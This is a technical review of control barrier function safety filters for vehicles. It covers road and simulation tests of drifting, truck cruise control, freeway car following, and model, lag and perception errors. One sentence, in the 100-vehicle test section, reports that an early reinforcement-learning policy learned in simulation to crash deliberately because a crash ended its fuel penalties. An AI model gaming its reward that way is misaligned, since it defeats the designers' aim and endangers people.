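In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on a much harder manoeuvre, drifting in figures of eight. The driver deliberately slid the car sideways while its motors and steering simulated a surface about as slippery as snow. The filter allows slides that conventional stability control would prevent, as long as the driver can still recover. Its safe set is an ellipse whose two variables are the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, and the rate at which the car is turning.

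The filter needed less than 50 microseconds per cycle on average. It intervened little during steady drifts but strongly near the edge of the ellipse, at one point adding 5.5 radians at the steering wheel, or most of a full turn. The car did not spin. When the team fed the driver's recorded inputs into a simulation without the filter, the simulated car spun out. This is weaker evidence than a second drive would be, because the simulation used the model the filter was built on, and a driver who felt the car starting to spin would have reacted.

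In April 2026 some of the same researchers tested a filter that was itself learned. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V for a car with eight state variables, too many to compute V on a grid. Most randomly chosen states are of little use for training because they are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe. The team therefore calculated trajectories that only just stay on the track, working backwards in time from states in which the car grazes the track's edge.

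With a short training run, this method reduced the filter's failure rate in simulation from 66% to 30%, and longer training reduced it to about 8%. Nobody can compute the exact V for this car, so the team judged the shape of the learned safe set by comparing it with a larger network's.

The filter was then tested on a small oval with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius, about 115 m per lap. The driver reached 13.5 m/s on the straights, and the filter cut the motor torque early enough for the car to enter the turns at 9.7 m/s. Each filter cycle took about 3 milliseconds, and the car stayed on the track. The early braking is the main achievement, since a barrier function based only on the present distance to the edge would not have intervened until the car was already in the turn. The test is limited evidence of reliability, because a few clean laps cannot rule out a failure rate of several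 per cent.

### A truck on the highway

Alan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Safety With Performance in Connected Automated Truck Control*, took a filter from a test track to a public highway. The nominal controller was a hand-designed cruise control that saved energy by planning the truck's speed over hills. A second controller kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, using radar and the GPS data that a car in front broadcast by radio. The filter passed on the lower of the two controllers' accelerations, as the time-gap filter did, while a human steered.

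The team showed that the rule keeps its guarantee for any required distance that grows with speed, as long as the second controller satisfies the barrier condition. Alan and colleagues chose their controller because it had performed safely in earlier experiments, rather than deriving it from a barrier function. They suggest that a proof may be possible for suitable settings. They therefore tested the filter's way of combining two controllers on the truck without a complete proof that it was safe.

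The track tests took place on a 3 km loop in Indiana. At first, the vehicle ahead was only a recording that the team played to the truck's computer, so a fault could not cause a crash. After 8 to 10 runs of each configuration, a human driver repeated the recorded speeds in a real car. The gap never closed to zero. Behind the recorded vehicle, with the filter on, the truck used 18% less energy than under the distance-keeping controller alone. The energy-saving controller alone saved 23% on an empty track, so the filter preserved most of the benefit.

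The highway test was on Interstate 75, in ordinary traffic and behind a car driven by a team member. During the filtered run of more than 15 km, the distance-keeping part of the filter took over three times, twice for the team's car and once for another vehicle. Some vehicles that cut in were faster than the truck, so the gap was already growing and the filter did not need to brake. The truck changed lanes to avoid conflicts with merging traffic. The radar and GPS measurements of the gap differed by up to 3.5 m, and the filter handled this by using whichever controller commanded less acceleration.

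### The demonstrations side by side

| Study | What proposed the action | Vehicle | Road | Other traffic | Constraint | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Undertrained learned policy | Simulated, 16 cm long | Four maps | None | Stay between road edges | 20 runs of 30 s | No collisions; 7.0 to 28.6 per run without the filter |
| Yan and colleagues | Learned policy | Simulated car, up to 10 m/s | Three lanes | Simulated | Safe distance to nearby vehicles | Episodes of up to 40 s | No collisions in normal traffic; 13.4% in adversarial traffic |
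| Shu and colleagues | Learned policy (language model) | Simulated car, 18–22 m/s on average | Three lanes | Simulated, three densities | Distance ahead and alongside, with slack | 300 runs of 60 s | 100%, 98% and 84% success |
| Vörös and colleagues | Human | Full-size car, 6–10 m/s | Virtual lane on a skidpad | None | Stay in lane | Short runs at three speeds | Stayed in lane; slightly left the safe set |
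| Dallas and colleagues (drifting) | Human | Full-size car, imitating low grip | Skidpad | None | Keep the slide recoverable | Not stated | No spin |
| Dallas and colleagues (oval) | Human | Full-size car, about 10–13.5 m/s | 115 m oval | None | Stay on the track | Not stated | Stayed on the track |
| Alan and colleagues (track) | Hand-written controller | Full-size truck | 3 km loop | Recorded leader, then one real car | Distance to vehicle ahead | 8–10 runs per configuration with the recording | Gap never closed; 18% energy saving |
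| Alan and colleagues (highway) | Hand-written controller | Full-size truck | Interstate 75 | Ordinary traffic and the team's car | Distance to vehicle ahead | One reported run of over 15 km | Three takeovers; 4.3% energy saving |

These results largely settle whether filters can run fast enough, at least for problems of this size. The slowest filter that corrects individual actions took 25 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 75 cm. They also show that a filter can protect a vehicle from a very bad driver. Xu and colleagues' policy hit a road edge almost once a second on its worst map, and Vörös and colleagues' driver was trying to leave the lane. The filters did not make the vehicles unpleasant or useless to drive. On the truck, the filter changed the commanded acceleration smoothly, while a simple switch between the same two controllers made it jump.

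None of the four full-size studies filtered a learned policy. Three had a human driver and the fourth a hand-written controller. The theorems hold for any nominal action, but only if their assumptions do, and a road test is meant to check those assumptions. Whatever proposes the actions determines where the car goes, and so which assumptions are tested hardest. A person trying to leave the lane is arguably a more demanding test than a policy trying to stay in it, but a network can reverse its steering command many times a second, which no human can do. The delay that Vörös and colleagues saw between steering and turning would then matter more.

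Only the truck, the RAV4 with the time-gap filter and, later, a fleet of 100 vehicles drove in traffic that the researchers did not control. A human steered the truck. The simulations suggest that traffic is the harder part, since the collision rate in Yan and colleagues' study rose from zero to 13.4% when only the behaviour of the other cars changed.

Each full-size vehicle also had to satisfy only one kind of constraint: staying in a lane or on a track, keeping a slide recoverable, or keeping its distance. On a highway, a car has to satisfy several of these at once, and they can conflict, as when the only way to avoid the vehicle ahead is to move towards one alongside. Shu and colleagues' planner handled distances to vehicles ahead and alongside together, but it was allowed to violate both constraints.

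## Tests in live freeway traffic

The RAV4 with the time-gap filter provides the most direct test of a barrier filter among drivers the researchers did not control. Gunter and colleagues drove it around Nashville, Tennessee, in December 2021 and January 2022, mostly on freeways. With the settings given earlier (T = 2 s and k = 0.1 per second), a time gap that starts at 2 s or more should never fall below 2 s, which makes the guarantee unusually easy to check.

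### A cruise control that ignores traffic

The nominal controller was unsafe by design. It held the speed the driver had set and received no information about the vehicle ahead, so on its own it would have hit a slower vehicle in front of it. The team tuned it to reach the set speed quickly, without regard for comfort. The filter therefore did all the distance-keeping, which made it easy to tell from the recordings which of the two was acting.

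Both programs ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A second device intercepted the acceleration commands from the car's factory cruise control and substituted the team's own. The factory electronics then converted each command into braking or throttle. The filter's model does not include this conversion. Because the two programs ran independently, a command could arrive up to 0.1 s late. The system controlled only acceleration and braking, and a trained driver sat ready to take over in difficult conditions.

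The team collected 1.9 hours of data with both controllers active and divided it into 106 car-following episodes. An episode starts when a new vehicle appears ahead, either by changing lanes or by coming within the radar's 250 m range. It ends when that vehicle leaves or another cuts in.

### Cut-ins and recovery

In 55 of the 106 episodes, the time gap was already below 2 s at the start. Gunter and colleagues count these as cut-ins, about one every two minutes. The theorem does not cover them because it applies only when the car starts in the safe set. The car also could not have prevented them by controlling its own speed.

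The filter can still restore the minimum gap after a cut-in makes h negative. The CBF condition then requires h to rise at a rate of at least k times the shortfall. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s when another vehicle cuts in 30 m ahead at the same speed. The minimum gap is 60 m, so the shortfall is 30 m and the upper bound on the car's acceleration is −1.5 m/s². In the model, the car brakes gently, is about 2 m/s slower than the other vehicle after four seconds, and halves the shortfall every seven seconds. If the other vehicle is more than 3 m/s faster than the car, the filter does nothing, because the gap is already growing quickly enough.

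The recordings contain examples of both, and Gunter and colleagues report that the car returned to a safe time gap after all 55 cut-ins.

### Violations without a cut-in

The other violations are harder to excuse. The team pooled the 51 episodes that began with a safe time gap and the part of any other episode after the gap had recovered to 2 s. The time gap in this pool should never have dropped below 2 s, but it fell as low as 1.17 s, and the largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 m.

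The two figures may come from different moments, but together they show that the shortest time gap occurred at low speed. At 1.17 s, the time gap was 0.83 s too short, so the shortfall in meters was 0.83 times the speed in m/s. Since no shortfall exceeded 8.7 m, the car was going at most about 10.5 m/s (23 miles per hour). At 30 m/s, a shortfall of 8.7 m would mean a gap of 51 m instead of 60 m, or a time gap of 1.7 s.

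Gunter and colleagues think the likely cause is a combination of errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, along with outside disturbances such as slopes. These errors need not be large. Suppose the car always brakes less than commanded by an amount e. While the filter is in control, h then follows

dh/dt = −k·h − T·e

and settles at −(T/k)·e, which is −20e with the team's constants. A steady error of 0.1 m/s² is about the effect of a 1% downhill slope that the car's electronics don't correct for, and it produces a shortfall of 2 m. An error of 0.44 m/s² would be enough for the full 8.7 m.

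With k = 1, the same errors would produce shortfalls a tenth as large, so the drawback of the team's gentler setting is that the filter corrects its mistakes slowly.

### A second test, in congestion

*Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2025) reports a further 1.17 hours of car following, this time in congested freeway traffic. The team checked separately whether the car stayed in the safe set, whether it returned after a cut-in put it outside, and whether it avoided collisions.

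When the car started inside the safe set, it sometimes left later, violating the constraint by up to 3.4 m, though 90% of the violations were under 2 m. The 3.4 m maximum is less than the 8.7 m in the earlier test, but the traffic was different, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter had improved.

Recovery from cut-ins mostly worked. When a merging vehicle had left the car more than 5 m short of the required gap, the car spent more than 98% of the time moving back towards the safe set. It makes sense that recovery is more reliable after large violations. With the constants of the first test, the filter is designed to reduce a 5 m shortfall at 0.5 m/s but a 1 m shortfall at only 0.1 m/s, and a braking error of 0.05 m/s² is enough to cancel the slower rate.

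Gunter and colleagues judge that the car remained far from any collision throughout. The smallest gap was 11.7 m, about two and a half car lengths. That would be a time gap of only 0.4 s at 30 m/s, but more than 2 s at 5 m/s, a common speed in a traffic jam.

They also compared the acceleration that the filter commanded with what the car achieved. They hypothesize that errors missing from the model make the car brake less than the filter specifies, contributing to the violations. The equation above shows why even slight under-braking would matter. A Link Lab summary of Gunter's research describes one attempted remedy, a more accurate model in which acceleration lags behind the command. A filter built on that model needs an estimate of the other vehicle's acceleration, which introduces its own errors.

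### A broken guarantee and a collision

The guarantee can fail long before the gap reaches zero. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision as long as it starts braking within one time gap of the one in front. The car therefore has 2 s to respond at a time gap of 2 s, and 1.17 s at a gap of 1.17 s. Even the shorter time is more than ten times the delay between the two programs, although the brakes add their own delay.

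A car can also satisfy the constraint when a collision is already unavoidable. At 30 m/s and 60 m from a stationary vehicle, the time gap is exactly 2 s, but the car needs 90 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². So although breaking the guarantee did not cause a crash, keeping it would not by itself have ruled one out.

Gunter and colleagues conclude from the first test that the filter greatly improved the safety of the nominal controller, which would otherwise have caused collisions. This is true, but the nominal controller ignored all other traffic, so any working adaptive cruise control would also have been much safer. A comparison with the RAV4's factory system, or with a policy already designed to keep its distance, would have better shown what the barrier function adds.

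The violations matter more than the improvement for anyone hoping to rely on the proof. The claim before the test was that once the time gap was safe, it would never fall below 2 s, regardless of the nominal controller's output. The test supports a much narrower claim, that with one nominal controller, and excluding cut-ins, the time gap stayed at 1.17 s or more during 1.9 hours of driving around Nashville. This is ordinary test evidence, like a count of miles without a crash, and it doesn't extend to situations the car never encountered.

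An engineer could set the filter to 3 s to get 2 s in practice. This would probably work well most of the time, but the extra second would be a guess based on the errors seen so far, unless someone could also prove a limit on their size.

The two tests together produced only about three hours of data, which may leave out the hardest moments. The 1.9 hours include only the time when both controllers were active, so if the trained driver took over because a situation looked dangerous, the results exclude what followed.

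### Learned controllers on Interstate 24

A learned policy might make very different demands on the filter than a controller that predictably holds a fixed speed. In *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025) used a CBF to supervise a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Other learned controllers have driven in traffic near Nashville with different kinds of protection.

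Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues tested a learned policy on four RAV4s on Interstate 24 in August 2021 (*From Sim to Real*). The policy was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which drivers slow down and speed up again for no visible reason. It received the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and proposed an acceleration. The team had trained it to save fuel, using a simulator that replayed recorded drives on the same road.

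The simulator had only one lane, so the vehicle ahead could never leave it. On the real road, the vehicle ahead might change lanes or disappear from the radar's view on a bend, and the measured gap could jump to 250 m. The policy had always kept gaps under 120 m during the later stages of training, and at high speed with more than 150 m of clear road ahead, it slowly braked. The team fixed this by blending in a constant acceleration of 0.75 m/s² when the gap was large. A time-gap filter would not have caught the problem, because slowing down on an open road makes the time gap longer.

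For safety, Lichtlé and colleagues wrapped the policy in a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, which reduces the commanded speed when the gap becomes too short. It is not a barrier function, and it intervenes much later than the time-gap filter. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule's original settings. With these, the rule starts to act at a gap of 6 m if both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, and at 31 m if the car is closing at 5 m/s. At 30 m/s, the time-gap filter requires 60 m in either case. For the road test, Lichtlé and colleagues changed the settings so that the rule would override the policy less often.

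The researchers acknowledged that safety is hard to guarantee fully on a real road, and told the drivers to switch the controller off whenever they had any doubt about it. The runs went safely, but the recordings show a car keeping a time gap of roughly three seconds. The safety rule would have had little effect at that gap, so the runs are evidence more about the policy than about its safety layer.

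### The 100-vehicle test

A much larger test took place on the same freeway from 14 to 18 November 2022, again to smooth traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A central server calculated target speeds for the road ahead, and a controller in each of 100 vehicles decided how to follow them. Most of the vehicles were Nissan Rogues, with some Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The team could command the RAV4's acceleration directly. On the other two models it could only change the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed but slows down to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead.

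The main learned controller ran on the Rogues, where it chose the speed and gap settings of the factory ACC. The gap setting had three levels, corresponding to time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s. The ACC used its own radar to decide how hard to brake. The learned controller received a signal showing whether there was a vehicle within about 80 m ahead, but not the distance to it. The time-gap filter could not have run on this information, because it needs both the gap and the leader's speed.

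Jang and colleagues write that this design "depends on stock safety behaviors" to protect the people in the car. They added their own limits, partly because drivers had complained about the ride. The speed setting had to be between 20 and 73 miles per hour, and no more than 5 above or 15 below the car's average speed over the last second. Within these limits, even a network that produced random numbers could have set at most a slightly higher speed and the shortest of the three gaps the manufacturer already allowed, so it could not have made the car drive into the vehicle ahead.

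This protection was useful because both the learned policy and the software around it could fail. In simulation, the first version of the policy learned to crash because a crash ended the run and with it the penalties for using fuel. Later versions had a different reward and did not do this. The surrounding software also had faults during the test week. On Monday, when only five cars were running the learned controller, the speed setting jumped to 59 miles per hour when a car came to a full stop. On Wednesday, the software mistook some eastbound positions for westbound ones, although the controller was meant to run only westbound. On Thursday, the server that supplied the target speeds responded slowly or not at all. The team corrected most of these faults overnight. While the faults lasted, the factory ACC still controlled the distance to the vehicle ahead whenever it was engaged.

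The fleet drove far more than the RAV4 that used the barrier filter. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports totals of 22,752 miles and 1,022 hours, an average of about 22 miles per hour. But these totals cover all recorded driving, including time when a human controlled the speed. At most 58 vehicles in the inbound traffic were under experimental control at once. The team also used tens of software versions during the week, only six of which ran on 50 or more vehicles, so no single version ran for close to 1,022 hours. Since a commercial ACC did the braking on most of the cars, the mileage is very weak evidence about barrier filters.

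Human drivers remained responsible throughout. The organisers chose 170 people from 702 applicants and trained them in person. The drivers steered, switched the system on like ordinary cruise control, and usually switched it off before leaving the freeway.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a hand-designed controller that ran on a RAV4 during the same week. The controller could disengage after a close cut-in or very strong braking by the vehicle ahead. The driver then restored a suitable gap by hand before switching it back on, so a person dealt with the situations in which a safety filter matters most.

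## Errors in the vehicle model

Every filter predicts the car's motion from equations, and errors in those equations probably caused the under-braking in the Toyota tests. More accurate equations exist, but Wabersich and colleagues list deriving, fitting and verifying a good model among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safe controller. A more detailed model can also make it harder to find a barrier function. Most filters therefore use one of a few simple models.

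### From a point to a car with tyres

The time-gap filter uses the simplest model, in which the car's acceleration is whatever the computer commands, or dv/dt = u. Alan and colleagues show what this leaves out for the truck they drove on Interstate 75. Ignoring the inertia of its spinning parts, the truck obeys

dv/dt = F/m − g·(sin φ + γ·cos φ) − c·v²/m

where F is the force from the engine and brakes, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, φ the slope of the road, γ the rolling resistance and c the air drag. This reduces to dv/dt = u only if the low-level software picks pedal positions that exactly cancel the other terms. The team measured how the truck responded to its pedals at various speeds and in various gears, and corrected for slope with elevation data they had collected on the same roads beforehand. The truck had no trailer. A filter for general use would need slope data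 for every road and a correction for every load.

To describe steering, most designers use the kinematic single-track model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. For a car with speed V, heading ψ, steering angle δ and wheelbase l (the distance between the axles), the model is

dx/dt = V·cos ψ, dy/dt = V·sin ψ, dψ/dt = (V/l)·tan δ.

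As *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) points out, these equations contain neither mass nor moment of inertia. They predict the same path for a loaded van on ice as for an empty one on dry asphalt.

*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compared this model with a much more detailed one on curves and concluded that sideways acceleration should stay below 0.5μg when the model is used, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the limit is 3.9 m/s². At 30 m/s, a car stays below this limit on any curve with a radius of more than about 230 m, which includes most highway curves. A smooth 3.5 m lane change peaks at about 1.4 m/s² if it takes four seconds, but at 5.5 m/s² if the car has to swerve the same distance in two seconds, so the model is least reliable in the emergencies a filter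 is for. The model is still popular, and *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it for a learned driving system.

A dynamic model adds the car's mass, sideways velocity and rate of turn, and it allows the tyres to slip. In the linear version, each tyre's sideways force is proportional to the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels. *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses this version at high speed because slip matters so much in racing. But a real tyre's force levels off at roughly μ times the weight it carries, while the force in the linear version keeps growing. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one study that puts the linear version's limit at a sideways acceleration of 0.4g and another that puts it at 0.2g. It also cites comparisons in which the simpler kinematic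 model may be better than the dynamic one.

Braking and steering also share the tyres' grip. With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, the tyres can deliver about 7.8 m/s² in total, so a car braking at 6 m/s² has about 5 m/s² left for turning. A filter that checks the two limits separately could plan a manoeuvre that needs more grip than the tyres have.

The most detailed of the usual models add the actuators. Brakes take time to build up force and a steering motor takes time to turn the wheels. Engineers often approximate this with a first-order lag,

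da/dt = (u − a)/ξ,

where a is the actual acceleration. After ξ seconds, a has moved about 63% of the way to a new command.

### One stop from 30 m/s

Suppose the filter's model says that the car will brake at 6 m/s² as soon as the computer commands it. Stopping from 30 m/s then takes 75 m. If the brakes have a lag of 0.4 s, the distance is

v²/(2b) + v·ξ − b·ξ²/2 = 75 + 12 − 0.5 = 86.5 m,

where b is the commanded braking. A car that started to brake 75 m from an obstacle would hit it at about 12 m/s (26 miles per hour).

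An error in the friction coefficient μ can be more dangerous. The shortest possible stopping distance is v²/(2μg), which at 30 m/s is 57 m when μ is 0.8 and 115 m when it is 0.4. If the filter assumes 0.8 and waits until the obstacle is 57 m away to brake, but μ is really 0.4, the car hits the obstacle at 21 m/s.

| Departure from the model | Distance to stop from 30 m/s when the filter commands 6 m/s² |
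|---|---|
| None | 75 m |
| Command arrives 0.1 s late | 78 m |
| 6% downhill slope, uncorrected | 83 m |
| Braking lag of 0.4 s | 86.5 m |
| 25% more mass, same braking force | 94 m |
| Friction of 0.4 | 115 m |

A controller that measures the car's deceleration and brakes harder when it is too low can correct most of the error from slope and load. It can't correct for low friction, because the tyres can't produce any more braking force. The filter has to detect the poor grip in advance, or assume it, and keep a longer distance.

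Late commands come partly from sampling and computation. A filter that runs 20 times a second and needs 25 milliseconds to compute may respond to a change 75 milliseconds after it happens, and a car at 30 m/s travels 2.3 m in that time. A delay adds more distance if the car is accelerating. A car accelerating at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s travels 3 m in 0.1 s and gains 0.5 m/s, which adds another 3 m to its stopping distance if it brakes at 5 m/s². These distances are small compared with the others in the table, and they are easy to bound.

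### Why lag breaks a barrier function

Lag also undermines the barrier condition itself. For the time-gap filter, h = s − T·v, so

dh/dt = vₗ − v − T·a.

Without lag, a equals the command u, and the filter can choose u to keep dh/dt high enough. With lag, a is the acceleration the brakes are already producing, and u affects only how a changes next, so no command can alter dh/dt immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a simple example of the same difficulty, in which the command sets an object's acceleration but h depends only on its position. A filter cannot enforce the basic condition in that example, even with an actuator of unlimited strength.

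A more realistic vehicle model can have the same effect. *Safe and Feasible Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernabei, 2025) reports that the standard CBF was no longer sufficient once a dynamic model replaced the kinematic one.

The usual response is a high-order CBF. The designer defines a second function,

h₁ = dh/dt + k·h,

which is zero or more exactly when the original condition holds. The filter then enforces a barrier condition on h₁, namely dh₁/dt ≥ −k₁·h₁. For the time gap, dh₁/dt contains da/dt and therefore the command. Solving for u gives

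u ≤ a + (ξ/T)·[aₗ − a + k(vₗ − v − T·a) + k₁·h₁].

Here aₗ is the leader's acceleration, which the filter now has to estimate as well.

Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, simulated a filter of this kind on a car that receives speeds by radio from vehicles further ahead. Without the filter, no settings of their cruise control met their safety condition once the lag exceeded about 0.3 s. With it, the car kept a safe time gap even with a lag of 1 s. But they did not limit braking in the model. A filter overcomes lag by commanding more braking than it needs until the real braking catches up, and brakes already at full force cannot provide this.

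High-order CBFs work for following because braking harder always raises dh₁/dt. *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Vörös and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering does not always affect dh₁/dt. The paper's safe set is an ellipse on a plot of the car's sideways position and heading, like the one in the skidpad tests. When the car is in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, h is at its maximum and the steering command has no effect on dh₁/dt. If the front wheels already point far enough to one side at that moment, h₁ falls faster than the condition permits and no command can prevent it, so h₁ is not a valid CBF.

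With the settings in that paper, a car at 10 m/s reaches this state when its wheels are turned more than about 2.5 degrees from straight. Near this state, the formula for the safe steering command divides by a number close to zero, so the command grows without limit. This caused the filter to fail in simulation while the car was in the middle of the lane.

Backstepping avoids the invalid condition. The designer first writes a steering rule e*(x) that would keep a car without lag in its lane. With e for the tangent of the actual steering angle, the new function is

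h_b = h − (e − e*)²/(2q),

where q is a positive constant. The subtracted term can't be negative, so h is at least zero whenever h_b is. The command changes e, so it appears in dh_b/dt. The drawback is that h_b can be negative when the car is perfectly safe, simply because its wheels differ from what the rule prescribes. In the lane-keeping comparison, backstepping gave the smallest safe region of the three methods tested. The designer also has to find a suitable rule first.

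### Compensating for a known lag

The third method in that comparison is the lag-compensating CBF. Chen and colleagues keep the original h, but evaluate it at a predicted state, where the car would be after ξ seconds if its position and heading kept changing at their present rates:

ŷ = y + ξ·V·ψ

ψ̂ = ψ + ξ·(V/l)·e

Here y is the sideways position. Differentiating these, with the equation for the lag, gives

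dŷ/dt = V·ψ̂ and dψ̂/dt = (V/l)·u.

For small heading angles, these are the equations of a car without lag. The old filter and its proof therefore apply unchanged to the predicted state, and there are no new constants to tune.

The real car has to be safe too. Because h curves downwards in every direction, a straight-line prediction from the present state never underestimates it, so

h(x̂) ≤ h(x) + ξ·dh/dt.

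If the filter keeps h(x̂) at zero or more, then dh/dt is at least −h/ξ. This is a barrier condition for the real state, so if h and h(x̂) both start at zero or more, they stay there.

The tests simulated a car travelling at 10 m/s in a straight lane 3.5 m wide, with a steering lag of 0.3 s. The filter designed without lag let the car leave the safe set. The lag-compensating filter kept it inside and used smaller steering angles than backstepping did. Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filter for Lane-Keeping Control*, had earlier simulated a filter without compensation at 20 m/s, and every trajectory that started in the safe set stayed there. But their simulated steering responded instantly, so a failure caused by lag could not have appeared.

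Compensating for the lag uses up more of the car's lateral margin at higher speeds. If the car is heading one degree towards the lane line, the predicted position is 5 cm closer to the line at 10 m/s and 16 cm closer at 30 m/s, and the car has only 85 cm to spare on each side. The proof requires the lag to be first-order, with a known ξ. Nobody has yet shown how well the method tolerates a wrong value of ξ on a real car, or a swerve in which the kinematic model fails. For car following, the prediction would also have to include the lead car's motion.

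### Margins for errors nobody can model

Designers can also leave the model alone and put a bound on its error. Suppose the real acceleration is u + d, where d is an unknown error of at most D. A robust CBF adds the worst effect of d to the condition. For the time gap, this gives

vₗ − v − T·u ≥ −k·h + T·D.

The original guarantee then holds for every error within the bound, but the car must keep an extra distance of T·D/k in steady traffic. This distance equals the shortfall that a steady error of D would otherwise cause. With the settings from the Toyota tests, a bound of 4.5 m/s² adds 90 m to the 60 m that the filter already requires at 30 m/s.

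An input-to-state-safe CBF is less conservative but permits a limited violation. It replaces the term T·D with T²/ε, where ε is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The error can still reduce dh/dt by up to T·D, but T²/ε − T·D is never less than −ε·D²/4. As a result, h can't fall below −ε·D²/(4k) if it starts above that value. The filter can run without a value for D, but the designer needs one to bound the violation.

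Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested this on a heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed a recorded leader that braked hard from 16 m/s. An ordinary CBF filter had worked in simulation, but it failed to keep the required distance in repeated runs on the truck because the braking lagged behind the command. The difference between commanded and actual braking reached about 4 m/s², so the team set the bound at 4.5 m/s². They also made ε grow with h, so that the margin is large near the leader and small further away.

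Each of the nine settings was run three times, and five kept the required distance. One of these, with a constant ε, added 4.7 m to the normal following distance of 25 m, but the theory guaranteed only that h would stay above −202.5 m, which is meaningless at such distances. A setting with a variable ε added the same distance and raised the guaranteed minimum to −4.4 m. The runs are good evidence that the method works on this truck, but even the better guarantee does not rule out a collision, because the required distance is only 2 m when both vehicles have stopped.

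The margin also affects other traffic. In a lane of 5 m cars travelling at 16 m/s, increasing every gap from 25 m to 29.7 m would reduce the number of vehicles per hour by about 14%. The most cautious setting added 25 m, which would cut the flow by nearly half. Longer gaps probably also lead more drivers to cut in.

The bound came from measurements on the truck, plus a small margin. Worn brakes or a heavy load could push the error d above it. The method handles low friction particularly badly. When braking falls short, the filter commands more, but once the tyres reach their limit, the vehicle cannot brake any harder and a stronger command only increases d.

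### A proof and a simulator that disagreed

Checking a proof by computer can remove mistakes in the algebra, but it can't show that the model matches the vehicle. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) ran into this problem in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* before any real car was involved. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that a car in a single lane would never hit the car ahead, however long the trip.

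The proof allows for several of these errors. The car's braking may vary as long as it can always reach some minimum, and its controller may run irregularly as long as it runs at least once every T seconds. The car must start far enough behind the leader that both can brake to a stop without touching. If both travel at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the car behind can guarantee only 5 m/s², they need a gap of 34 m. Before allowing any action other than braking, the filter adds to the required gap the distance the car could lose before its next check. The model has no actuator lag, but designers could account for a lag of ξ seconds by adding ξ to T, because a car whose brakes do nothing for ξ seconds travels at least as far as one with that lag.

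Prebet and colleagues then applied the result to a neural network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. The written specification for the task came with highway-env, the simulator that Shu and colleagues used for their language-model driver. The two disagreed in several ways:

- In the default configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would "brake" to a target of 15 m/s and speed up.
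- The other cars followed a model that researchers had developed to study congestion, and they rarely braked hard.
- The simulated car could always brake at full strength, while the specification allowed for weaker brakes.
- The simulator moved the cars in discrete time steps, while the proof treated motion as continuous.

Prebet and colleagues report that they corrected the actions and trained a new network, which had no crashes in 1,000 runs in the simulator's usual traffic. They then searched for every situation in which the network could choose an action that the proof did not allow, and found 14,917 regions of such situations. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in the usual traffic, all of which braking would have avoided. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its minimum braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without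 a filter derived from the proof and in none with it.

The filter had little effect on the network's average score in the usual traffic. One version replaced unsafe actions with a fallback, which lowered the score from 17.63 to 16.72. Another used the safe action that the network rated highest, and the score did not change.

The team trained a second network with emergency stops included, and it too completed 1,000 runs without a crash. The search still found thousands of starting points from which this network crashed. In 221 of these cases, the simulated car crashed even when it braked as the proof requires, because of the simulation's time steps. In the simplest stepping scheme, the car covers each step at the speed it had at the start of the step, so a braking car travels too far. With steps of 0.1 s, a stop from 30 m/s is 1.5 m too long. These braking crashes disappeared when the team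 used finer steps, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that the error could equally be in the formal model. They could check a document to settle the matter, whereas on a road this would require measurements of the car. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. This also weakens the evidence from Shu and colleagues' runs. If their simulated traffic used the default driving model, their car rarely had to respond to the car ahead braking hard, and its 100% success rate in light traffic is little evidence of how it would handle emergency stops.

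## Errors in what the car perceives

Correct equations do not help a filter that starts from the wrong state. Hsu and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the state "always a simplification", but they assume it through most of their review, as most of the literature does.

A filter that receives a wrong state estimate can approve a dangerous action while satisfying its own condition. Suppose the car with the time-gap filter is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a stationary vehicle. The upper bound on its acceleration is then −15 m/s², harder braking than any ordinary car can manage. If the radar misses that vehicle and instead reports one 150 m away moving at 30 m/s, the bound becomes +4.5 m/s². The policy may then accelerate towards the stationary vehicle, and the filter records the constraint as satisfied with 90 m to spare.

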